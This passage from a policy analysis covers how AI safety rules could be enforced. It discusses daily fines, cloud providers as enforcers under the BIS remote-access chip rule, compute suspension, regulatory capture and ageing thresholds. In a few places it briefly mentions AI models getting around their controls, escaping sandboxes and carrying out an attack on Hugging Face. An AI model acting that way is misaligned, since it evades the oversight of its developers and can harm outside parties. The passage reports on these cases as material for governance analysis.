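Several American lawmakers want fines that grow until the company complies. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in September 2026. It would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to issue binding standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The penalty figure comes from a weak source, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous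 consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner will keep trying. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Warner had also introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act in July. It would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a model 21 days before launch, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would ban the release of advanced models whose developers do not take part in a federal testing programme. The penalty would be high enough to hurt even the largest companies, according to Biometric Update's *bill before congress would push federal oversight into frontier ai*. In New York, lawmakers have proposed a "RAISE Act 2.0" that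 would also require a senior officer to certify the company's filings, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. A named manager would then have to vouch for each statement, whereas a fine falls on the shareholders.

The table shows how long one continuing violation would have to last before the penalties equalled Marlock's gain of 200 million.

| Proposal | Penalty per day | Days to reach 200 million |
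|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act | At least $100,000 | At most 2,000 |
| Schatz-Warner bill | Up to $250,000 | At least 800 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million | At most 200 |
| RAISE Act 2.0, first violation | Up to $1 million | At least 200 |
| RAISE Act 2.0, later violation | Up to $3 million | At least 67 |

Daily penalties work well against a firm that refuses to file a document or hand over test results, because it owes more each day and gains nothing by dragging out the case. A firm that misses a deadline by accident and corrects the mistake the next morning pays little or nothing.

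Daily penalties work less well against a short violation with a quick reward. Marlock needs only six weeks to finish its assessment. If it launches first and finishes the assessment while the model is on sale, ending the violation after 42 days, it would owe at most $10.5 million for that one violation under the Schatz-Warner bill. Even at the highest rate in RAISE Act 2.0, Marlock would owe $126 million and still be $74 million ahead.

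## Cloud compute providers as regulated firms and as enforcers

Daily penalties would leave Marlock ahead because its early launch earned more than it would owe. If a regulator could instead make Marlock's cloud provider refuse its new training runs for six weeks, Marlock would lose about as much time as it gained by skipping the assessment. No current law gives a safety regulator that power, but researchers have proposed it. Since November 2026, the US Commerce Department has similarly restricted the supply of computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

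Compute providers can have two roles. As regulated firms, they have duties such as obtaining export licences and protecting personal data. As intermediaries, they help the state supervise others, much as banks do when they check customers for money laundering. A know-your-customer check belongs to both roles, because the provider has a duty to carry it out and the state learns about the customer from the result. A provider that doesn't ask who its customer is breaches its own duty, but if it asks properly and the customer lies, the customer is at fault.

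### What an intermediary does

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out four tasks for compute providers. As securers, they protect data centres against the theft of model weights. As record keepers, they note who used how much computing and when. As verifiers, they check a customer's identity and whether its activity matches what it told the regulator. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off a customer that breaks the rules. Airlines already do similar work for governments by keeping passenger records, checking identities and refusing to let some people board.

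Egan and Heim (2023) had worked out the identity check in more detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Under their proposal, providers would verify every customer whose use passed a set number of operations, report those that matched a high-risk profile and refuse service where the government required it. They saw an advantage over export controls on chips, because a provider can limit or end a customer's access at any time, while officials cannot recall an exported chip. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, partly because it would cost US providers sales and push China to develop its own supply.

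Know-your-customer rules are much older in finance, and firms there often ignore them. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms around the world that set up companies for clients. Under international standards, these firms should establish who their clients are. In 48 per cent of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it asked for none at all. Reminding firms of the standards did not make them more careful, and offering them extra money to ignore the standards made them less careful. A cloud provider that rents out hundreds of chips negotiates a contract, which gives it more chances to notice a false name than someone answering an email has, but it also has far more money at stake.

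### The proposals of 2024

The US government proposed two rules in 2024 that would have covered cloud companies, both linked to Executive Order 14110. In January, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The rule would have let the department restrict or prohibit accounts from particular customers or countries.

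In September, BIS proposed that developers report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations. Owners of computing clusters with a peak of more than 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips, would have had to report too. Companies would mostly have reported their own activity, rather than their customers' activity as cloud providers would have under the January proposal. Heim and colleagues wanted cloud providers to report on American customers as well, so that officials could spot risks arising at home, but neither proposal required this.

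The Biden administration did not finalise either proposal before leaving office, and President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. A third measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required export licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### The remote-access rule step by step

BIS returned to the subject with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed explained in the first section. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so

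1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

The threshold therefore comes to 758 H100 chips. According to the National Law Review, 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips are enough to pass it. Chips in separate data centres count together if a network lets the sites share work as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting its capacity among such sites.

The BIS threshold measures how fast the rented chips could run, while Egan and Heim had wanted to count the total operations a customer performs. The two measures can give opposite results. A customer that rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold, but one that rents 700 for a year stays below it despite doing about 46 times as much computing.

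The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States if a customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or one of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS also applies the rule to customers from elsewhere that train models for such a company or supply models to it. A Singaporean developer could therefore fall under the rule if it rents 800 H100s and provides the resulting model to a Chinese retailer.

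Law firms describe the threshold differently when a data centre has several customers. WilmerHale describes it as counting the combined access of all covered companies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to a single company and advises data centres to track computing for each customer group. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s, the data centre is over the threshold on WilmerHale's description but perhaps not on Katten's.

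Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. BIS expects a supplier to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. The supplier must be able to show BIS what it learned.

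If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign. If it ships without resolving the doubt, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use, so a distributor can no longer protect itself by not asking.

A supplier that ships without a licence must also tell the buyer in writing that later using the chips for a covered customer above the threshold requires permission from BIS. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence even though the chips never move. WilmerHale points out that the licence requirement also applies to operators that had no part in importing the chips.

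The monthly reports belong to another part of the rule. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Shipments to recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports them to BIS by the first business day of the next month. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report lists the parties, their ultimate parents, and the chips' destination, number and total processing performance. BIS therefore learns where US companies keep their chips in these countries, but not necessarily who rents them.

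Data centres that were already serving covered customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content, provided the supplier files a report. But Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to give operators of such systems only the same 90 days.

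The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company could therefore rent 800 H100s in Texas without triggering the rule, though other US sanctions might still bar the deal.

### How suppliers bring data centres under the rule

BIS would struggle to find the operator of every small data centre in Southeast Asia and explain the rule to them, but their chip suppliers already have contracts and contact details for them. The supplier informs the operator of its duty in a written notice, much as BIS would by letter, and asks questions that require a reply. The operator has a strong reason to answer because it may otherwise get no more chips.

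The most useful part of the BIS rule for other regulators is probably its presumption about silence, under which a data centre that gives no answer has to satisfy its supplier before it can buy. New York City, by contrast, could learn almost nothing from the employers that posted no bias audit. An honest operator with poor records may lose a sale under the BIS rule, but it can recover by checking its customers and sending the results.

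The duty may spread further through private contracts. Katten advises data centres to write contracts that forbid resale to covered companies and allow audits, suspension and termination. It also suggests that lenders make a breach of the BIS export rules grounds for declaring a loan in default. A lender could then act on a breach before American officials noticed it.

Suppliers may also go beyond what the rule requires. Shortly before the rule came out, Nvidia was reportedly telling foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). After it came out, chip sellers reportedly told smaller specialist cloud providers, known as neoclouds, that they would not supply chips if any capacity went to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to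 Chinese firms*, citing CNBC). The rule itself still allows a data centre to rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence.

Sellers have good reason to be this cautious, because tracing every customer's ownership is expensive and a mistake could lead to a penalty, while refusing a sale costs little if someone else will buy the chips. Akshita Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, reports that sellers appeared to be looking for other buyers for chips meant for data centres that would serve Chinese customers.

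Banks have behaved similarly. In *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015), the World Bank reported that three quarters of the large international banks it surveyed had cut back the accounts they hold for banks abroad. Money-laundering rules and low profits were among the reasons. A regulator that uses intermediaries has to watch for lawful customers losing service, and those customers have little reason to complain to the agency that caused the problem.

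### Disputes over the rule

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS had reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It now presents the new rule as a logical extension of its controls on chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). On this view, BIS still regulates hardware, by setting conditions on where a supplier may send it and how the recipient may use it.

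That is a fair answer for chips shipped after the rule took effect, but a weaker one for services that already existed. An operator may have bought its chips lawfully in 2025 and rented them to the same Chinese customer ever since. It has not exported anything or changed how it uses the chips, yet BIS says it needs a licence to continue. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

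The claim that part of the ban has applied since 2023 is harder to defend. In the introduction to the new rule, BIS says that chips were always "for" a Chinese company if that company was the exclusive or main remote user of the data centre, with more than 50 per cent of its computing. The older wording can be read that way. If a Malaysian operator builds a data centre for a single Chinese tenant, it is natural to say the chips are for the tenant. But the sentence Holland & Knight quotes from the older regulation contains no percentage, so a company reading it in 2024 could not have known that the threshold was 50 per cent.

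The old test and the new threshold can also produce different results for the same data centre, as these examples with one Chinese customer show.

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to the Chinese customer | New threshold (758 chips) | Older rule, as BIS reads it (over 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 (60%) | Below | Covered |
| 2,000 | 800 (40%) | Above | Not covered |
| 10,000 | 700 (7%) | Below | Not covered |

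An operator that checks only the new threshold would therefore miss the problem with the smallest of these data centres.

Officials had given firms little warning of the 50 per cent test. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department published guidance on sales of chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Quartz (2026) reported that the guidance did not require operators to stop using affected chips already in their data centres. An operator that read the guidance in June could reasonably have kept using those chips.

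BIS now says that companies that broke the older rule should disclose it themselves. A company that does so would admit to violating an interpretation that BIS had not published when the company signed its contracts. If it stays silent, it risks a larger penalty if BIS finds out. Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer before disclosing. BIS would probably learn more if it promised not to penalise arrangements that ended by February, because it mainly wants to know which data centres Chinese developers use now.

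WilmerHale also doubts that Congress gave BIS the power to issue every part of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers goods, software and technology, and BIS supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have extended the law to remote access. The bill passed the House but not the Senate. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, told Congress that existing controls on physical exports do not apply to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Lawyers for a data centre could argue that the bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had this power. BIS could answer that agencies often ask Congress to confirm a disputed power, and that one member's speech does not change what the 2018 Act means.

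A court may take a long time to decide the question. The Commerce Department cited the 2018 Act when it issued the rule without first asking for public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Act exempts export rules from most of the ordinary law under which companies challenge federal agencies. The question may therefore reach a judge only when a company defends itself against a penalty. Few small operators could afford that defense, especially if their suppliers had already stopped selling to them.

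Small foreign data centres can reasonably complain about the cost of compliance, because few of them have staff who can trace a customer through holding companies in several countries. Suppliers have to ask whether any of a data centre's customers have covered owners, including those that rent ten chips. This undercuts the usual reply that the threshold limits the work to big contracts. An operator should know who its big customers are, since one that rents 758 H100s all year pays about $13 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. BIS could reduce the burden by requiring full ownership checks only for customers above, say, a tenth of the threshold and accepting a short declaration from the rest. A company could split its rental among shell companies to stay below that line, so the operator would also have to look for small customers that share a payment account or an administrator.

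### Developers that own their data centres

The remote-access rule treats customers according to where they are headquartered, so a Chinese developer needs a licence even if its safety practices are excellent, and a US developer can keep renting chips even if it breaks SB 53. Heim and colleagues want providers to help enforce rules on how developers behave. For that to work, developers must depend on rented computing, providers must be able to see violations and willing to act on them, and a developer that loses one provider must be unable to switch to another.

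Some of the largest developers, including Google and Meta, train models in their own data centres, and xAI built a large one in Memphis. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal computing division as a provider, so that a developer could not escape the rules by calling its use internal. The division would keep the same records as a cloud company and report to the same regulator.

In-house records would still help. In the invented audit of Tarnwell, the auditors used the log of all jobs on the company's computers to find two tests that the safety team had not reported. A law requiring every owner of a large cluster to keep such a log would preserve this kind of evidence. But if Google's data-centre staff found that Google's researchers had broken a rule, they would be reporting colleagues who work for the same chief executive, and they could hardly cut off the researchers' computing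 access without the company's consent.

A regulator could instead act through the chip maker. Meta buys many of its chips from Nvidia, which could stop deliveries. But the chips Meta already has would keep working, so this would affect Meta only when it needed to expand. It would work even less well on Google, which designs much of its own AI hardware.

### What providers can see

Cloud providers know more about a customer's computing than most regulators do. They bill by the chip-hour and collect basic technical data on how their machines run. According to Heim and colleagues, these records are probably enough to estimate how much computing a customer used and to tell whether it was training a large model or running a finished one. But to convert chip-hours into operations, the provider has to guess what fraction of their peak speed the customer's chips reached.

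In the first section's example, 25,000 H100s ran for 116 days, or 69.6 million chip-hours, and reached 10^26 operations at 40 per cent of their peak speed. At 30 per cent the total is 7.5 × 10^25, and at 50 per cent it is 1.25 × 10^26. From the bill alone, the provider can therefore tell that the customer is close to the state laws' threshold, but not whether the customer has crossed it. That rough figure would be enough for a regulator to know whom to ask.

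Most of what the frontier laws require is harder to see from a data centre.

| What a regulator wants to know | What a provider could find out |
|---|---|
| Has the developer trained a model above 10^26 operations? | A rough answer from chip-hours |
| Who owns the developer? | The answer, if the provider checks and the customer does not deceive it |
| Did the developer's group earn more than $500 million? | Little beyond what is already public |
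| Did the developer run the tests its framework promises? | Nothing reliable without access to its code and data |
| Did a model get around its controls? | Only signs such as unusual network traffic or use of machines |

Providers are therefore best placed to help with registration. DIGIT could ask them which customers had used more than about 50 million chip-hours on H100s or the equivalent, and compare the answers with its public list. The comparison could also turn up smaller frontier developers, which do not have to register.

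A developer could still hide its total compute by using several providers. A single training run is hard to divide because the chips must exchange data constantly, but a company can easily do the original training with one provider and the reinforcement learning with another. Although the state laws add together the compute used in both stages, each provider knows only how much it supplied. Egan and Heim say providers would have to cooperate with one another and with the government to prevent this. They also ask the government to explain what information competition law lets rival providers share.

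### Confidentiality

Egan and Heim argue that their scheme does not require sacrificing privacy, because providers already hold the usage data. But the data becomes more sensitive when it is shared outside the billing department. A sudden rise in a developer's chip-hours can reveal when its next model is due and roughly how large it will be. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing and also develop AI models, so a developer may be renting chips from a competitor.

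The risk is smaller if each provider reports only to the regulator, and only when a customer passes a threshold. The regulator can add up the figures itself, so rival providers need not exchange them. Each provider would also have to keep its compliance staff separate from the people who develop and sell its own models.

Checking whether a customer ran a promised test would be much more intrusive. Heim and colleagues think that "confidential computing" could eventually help, though they say it needs more research. This hardware keeps data encrypted while a program uses it and can certify which program ran. A developer might use it to prove that it ran a particular evaluation on a particular model without showing the provider either one. A regulator would still have to judge whether the test was any good.

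Foreign customers also worry that a US provider may have to give the US government its records of their training runs. Heim and colleagues expect this to affect whether foreign public bodies buy from American cloud providers. Countries could reduce the concern by agreeing that each receives records only on developers under its own jurisdiction, but American companies would still hold most of the records.

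### Whether providers would act against large customers

A provider loses money when it refuses a customer. At $2 per chip-hour, a developer that rents 25,000 H100s all year pays $438 million. No provider would give up that revenue to avoid a flat fine of $1 million, the maximum for a first violation in New York. The export rule is a stronger deterrent because its penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. A law that relied on providers to enforce safety duties would need a penalty that grew with the value of the contract.

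Providers that invest in their customers have even more to lose by cutting them off. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. If Amazon cut off Anthropic, it would lose the rental income and reduce the value of its stake. An investor might instead use its influence to quietly persuade a company to fix a problem. The regulator would then never hear about a problem that the provider, as an intermediary, is supposed to report.

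Suppliers have dropped large customers that officials were already scrutinizing. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China, had reportedly agreed to deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion. ABC News reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The timing suggests that the request influenced Nvidia, although the official account does not include the company's reasons.

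Nvidia also acted before the state imposed a comparable measure. Rimjhim Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Commerce Department has faced criticism for not putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. A supplier can act quickly as an enforcer because it can refuse a sale without proving anything in court, but it could also refuse an innocent customer, who would have nobody to appeal to.

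The Megaspeed case is weak evidence for relying on a provider's own judgement. Nvidia had other buyers, and the suspected breach of export law exposed Nvidia itself to penalties. A cloud company that suspected a developer of ignoring its own safety framework would face no such penalty today. It would be safer to make the provider report what it sees and let a public authority decide whether to cut off a customer.

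### Where else customers can go

A US developer that lost access to one large cloud could turn to several others or to the neoclouds. Moving would take time, because engineers tune their programs to particular chips and networks, and few providers have tens of thousands of chips free at once. But rival providers would want the business, so an order to deny computing would have to bind every provider the regulator can reach.

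Regulation of cloud providers would have to bind providers abroad, or developers could move their training there. Heim and colleagues regard adoption by several countries as essential for this reason. The United States has unusual influence because its export rules apply to American chips anywhere in the world, including those built into a foreign manufacturer's servers. California and New York have no similar reach, so the operator of a data centre in Norway could ignore an order from New York's Attorney General if it had no business in the United States.

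China could do most of its AI computing without rented chips. Singh reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated before the rule that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If the estimate is right, cutting off all remote access at the end of 2026 would leave Chinese developers with three quarters of their computing. That would slow the developers that rent most heavily, but China would keep its own data centres, and its chip makers would gain customers.

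Losing a quarter of its computing still does a country serious harm, and the BIS rule can achieve its aim without stopping Chinese AI altogether. Safety enforcement is different because a developer that moves to a supplier beyond the regulator's reach may continue the conduct the regulator objected to, with less oversight.

### Denial of computing as a sanction

The strongest case for cutting off computing is that it can stop a dangerous activity in progress. If officials learn that a developer is training a model in an insecure sandbox, a provider can suspend the machines the same day, while a fine may take two years. A temporary suspension is also easy to reverse.

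Cutting off a developer's cloud access completely would harm people who had nothing to do with the violation. The same provider may run the finished models that the developer's customers use, so a hospital could lose a service because the developer filed a false report about an unrelated model. Regulators could limit the damage by suspending new training and leaving existing services running, but only if the provider can tell the two apart.

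Training has become harder to distinguish from serving customers since Heim and colleagues wrote. During much of reinforcement learning, the model is producing answers, so the computers do the same work as when they serve customers. A developer under suspension could therefore try to hide reinforcement learning among its ordinary services. The provider might notice machines periodically updating the model's weights, but Heim and colleagues list evasion of this kind of detection among the unsolved problems.

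A law that allowed suspension would have to name the authority that can order it, set a maximum length and give the developer a quick way to challenge the order in court. It should also ensure that a provider that obeys the order can't be sued for breach of contract. A six-week suspension of training would be a good penalty for Marlock's breach. But if Marlock owned its data centres, the regulator would have to send the order to Marlock itself and would need inspectors to check that the machines had stopped.

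## Few firms, fast change and small regulators

An inspector who visits Marlock's data centre has to be able to tell whether a training run has stopped, and regulators employ few people who can. New York's AI office, DIGIT, made its first full-time hire only in September, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Small staffs limit what officials can do with any tool. The industry also affects what the tools can achieve, because it has very few firms and they release new models every few months.

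### A handful of firms

Supervision should be easier when there are few firms. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which would be three for each of the twelve companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations about two inspectors at each plant, though they have a large agency behind them. Three people can read everything a developer publishes and remember what it told them before, and a developer that misleads them has to deal with the same three people again.

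When there are few firms, each one has more power over the state. If a food inspector closes one bakery out of a hundred, its customers can go to another. A leading AI model is much harder to replace, and government departments may be using it themselves. An EU official told the news agency AFP that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on US technology (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

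A single dispute can also cost a small office a lot. The Ukrainian news site Finance.ua reports that New York's budget sets aside $10.4 million for the RAISE Act, and that money must cover computer systems as well as staff. A contested case against a large developer, with expert witnesses on both sides, could cost millions, though the Attorney General's own budget would cover much of it. If the courts hear one case every two years, developers will wait a long time to learn what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means.

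### Regulatory capture

People move between a small industry and the offices that supervise it, which raises fears of regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test for claims of capture. A critic must identify what the public interest required, show that regulation moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended and caused the shift.

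OpenAI has asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, says the extra costs could create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from newer competitors. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it warned California's governor about rules that large firms can afford but young ones often can't.

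The moat argument works only if the new duties apply to small firms. If the monitoring duty had the same revenue threshold as SB 53's heaviest duties, it would not apply to start-ups, and OpenAI's main rivals, such as Google and Anthropic, could afford to comply. OpenAI says its new safeguards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it still has an interest in making those rivals spend as much. But if the safeguards make models safer, the public benefits too, and Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture.

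OpenAI may also have made the request because it learned from its models' attack on Hugging Face a month earlier. Kimura thinks both explanations can be true. California could find out more by proposing an amendment that exempts small firms but makes developers report every sandbox escape, including those that harm nobody else, because a company that wanted to keep out competitors would have little reason to support it.

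The later careers of the people behind *Trust but Verify* are weaker evidence of industry influence than they may seem. The Carnegie report credits 13 writers and five advisers. Three of these people have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES, and two of the writers now work at Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research. According to the report's notes, all five finished their work on it before they moved. The report also recommends getting more information about serious incidents to the government, which does little to favor developers. Still, a writer who hopes to work for a developer may soften their wording long before applying, and a list of job changes can't reveal that.

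Studies of other agencies disagree about how the prospect of a future job affects officials' work. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to law firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined private law firms had mostly pursued tougher cases, perhaps to show off their skill. An AI evaluator could impress a future employer either by being lenient or by showing skill in tough evaluations.

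Chip exports provide a more serious example. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to a New York Times account cited in the roundup, Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the department then handed the case to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and a transfer to prosecutors can mean officials are taking a case more seriously. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, about a year after the transfer and amid a public scandal over Nvidia.

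The H200 decision meets two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test, because Nvidia asked for the change and got it. People disagree about the remaining part, whether the decision went against the public interest. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which would make the decision good policy even though Nvidia wanted it.

The usual reply to worries about capture is that regulators need expertise from the industry. A regulator that refused to hire anyone from it would have to judge safety tests without people who had run one. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has more than 100 technical staff. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, some came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut. DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, was the chief lawyer of a company that sells compliance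 software.

That reply justifies hiring from the industry, but regulators can still control what the new staff work on. They could bar an evaluator from cases about a former employer for two years. If five companies make up most of the work, the office loses that person for about a fifth of it, which a small team would notice but could manage. Ayres and Braithwaite, who proposed the enforcement pyramid, also suggested giving a public interest group the same information the regulator has, so that someone outside the relationship could object to a lenient deal. A developer would resist sharing security details with campaigners, but the group could still see when officials and developers met and what each side asked for.

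### Model releases and reporting cycles

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, and AFP reported that the company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, on 3 September. This is only one gap between releases at one company, but it gives a rough point of comparison for duties that developers must repeat at fixed intervals.

| Duty or check | Interval | New models in that time, at one every eight weeks |
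|---|---|---|
| Summary of risks from internal use, in New York | Three months | 1 or 2 |
| Review of the safety framework, in New York | At most a year | 6 or 7 |
| Independent audit in Illinois | A year | 6 or 7 |
| Disclosure statement in New York | Two years | 13 |
| The Commission's review of the Code of Practice | At most two years | 13 |

The longest gaps in the table aren't necessarily the worst. New York's disclosure statement mostly contains names, addresses and owners, which change more slowly than models do. The quarterly summaries are a bigger problem. New York's financial regulator has set quarterly deadlines for them, according to the National Law Review guide. If a company's staff start using a new model the day after one deadline, officials may not read about it for three months. By then it could have released the model and started using its successor.

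Duties triggered by an event keep up with fast change better than duties on a fixed schedule. A developer that has to publish a transparency report with each new model publishes more reports when it releases more models. A state could also require a summary within, say, ten days of a developer's first internal use of a new model. DIGIT would learn of that use sooner, without having to read monthly reports from companies where nothing had changed.

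Lawmakers sometimes move fast too. New York's legislators have proposed a second RAISE Act before the first takes effect. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the new bill would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, let officials look more closely at how companies develop models, and potentially limit the computing power companies use. A quick amendment can fix a bad definition, but it also means that a developer may build its procedures around a law that changes within a year.

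### Thresholds that age

The thresholds for coverage also go out of date, and can end up covering too many firms or too few. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford a training run above the limit. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 69.6 million chip-hours in the earlier example cost about $139 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run costs about $35 million four years later. A university spin-off might then have to file incident reports for a model that nobody considers advanced.

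Meanwhile, developers learn to get more out of each operation. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues, the operations needed after t months are

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/8)

A level of ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, well below the state laws' threshold and just above the EU's. This estimate is uncertain because the required computation could halve as slowly as every 14 months or as quickly as every five. The slowest rate would give about 3 × 10^25 operations. The fastest would give about 3.6 × 10^24, and the EU's presumption would not apply to the model either.

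Companies can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distillation if the developer spent at least $5 million on it, according to a briefing on Mondaq. The final law's definition of a frontier model counts only training operations.

How much these gaps matter depends on a law's purpose. The leading developers also use more computing each year, so a fixed computing threshold will keep covering them. It will miss companies a year or two behind, whose models may by then have the abilities that first worried lawmakers. Raising the threshold would exempt the university spin-off but miss more of these companies, while lowering it would cover more of them but leave the spin-off covered too.

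The revenue test has a similar weakness. The $500 million threshold isn't indexed to inflation, so with inflation at 3 per cent a year it would be worth only about $372 million in today's money after ten years. A well-funded company with nothing to sell can also stay below the threshold. Safe Superintelligence, a US start-up founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year without a product on the market. However large its training runs become, California won't require a safety framework from it until it earns enough revenue or joins a group that does.

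| Rule | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by a delegated act that Parliament or the member states can block |
| California SB 53 | The legislature; the Department of Technology recommends changes each year |
| New York RAISE Act | The legislature; DIGIT can recommend changes in its annual report |
| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature, since the numbers are in the statute |
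| US export rule | BIS, by issuing a new rule |

Another advantage of the AI Act is that the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if it is as capable as those above that threshold. To do so, officials must show that the model is that capable, which takes evaluators. BIS faces the fewest obstacles to changing its rules, but this means firms can't rely on them. In 2025 the agency dropped the AI Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it.

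### Staff and money

Officials give different figures for the number of staff at the AI Office. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said it had more than 140. Over 40 of those were in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The European Commission's website gives more than 125 staff in six units, and AFP used about the same figure in October. The website may be out of date, or the two counts may include different people.

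Most of these people do other work, such as promoting AI in industry. In August 2026 the two units that enforce the Act had 71 people between them, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Fortune (2026) reported 38 extra people in July, probably for the same posts.

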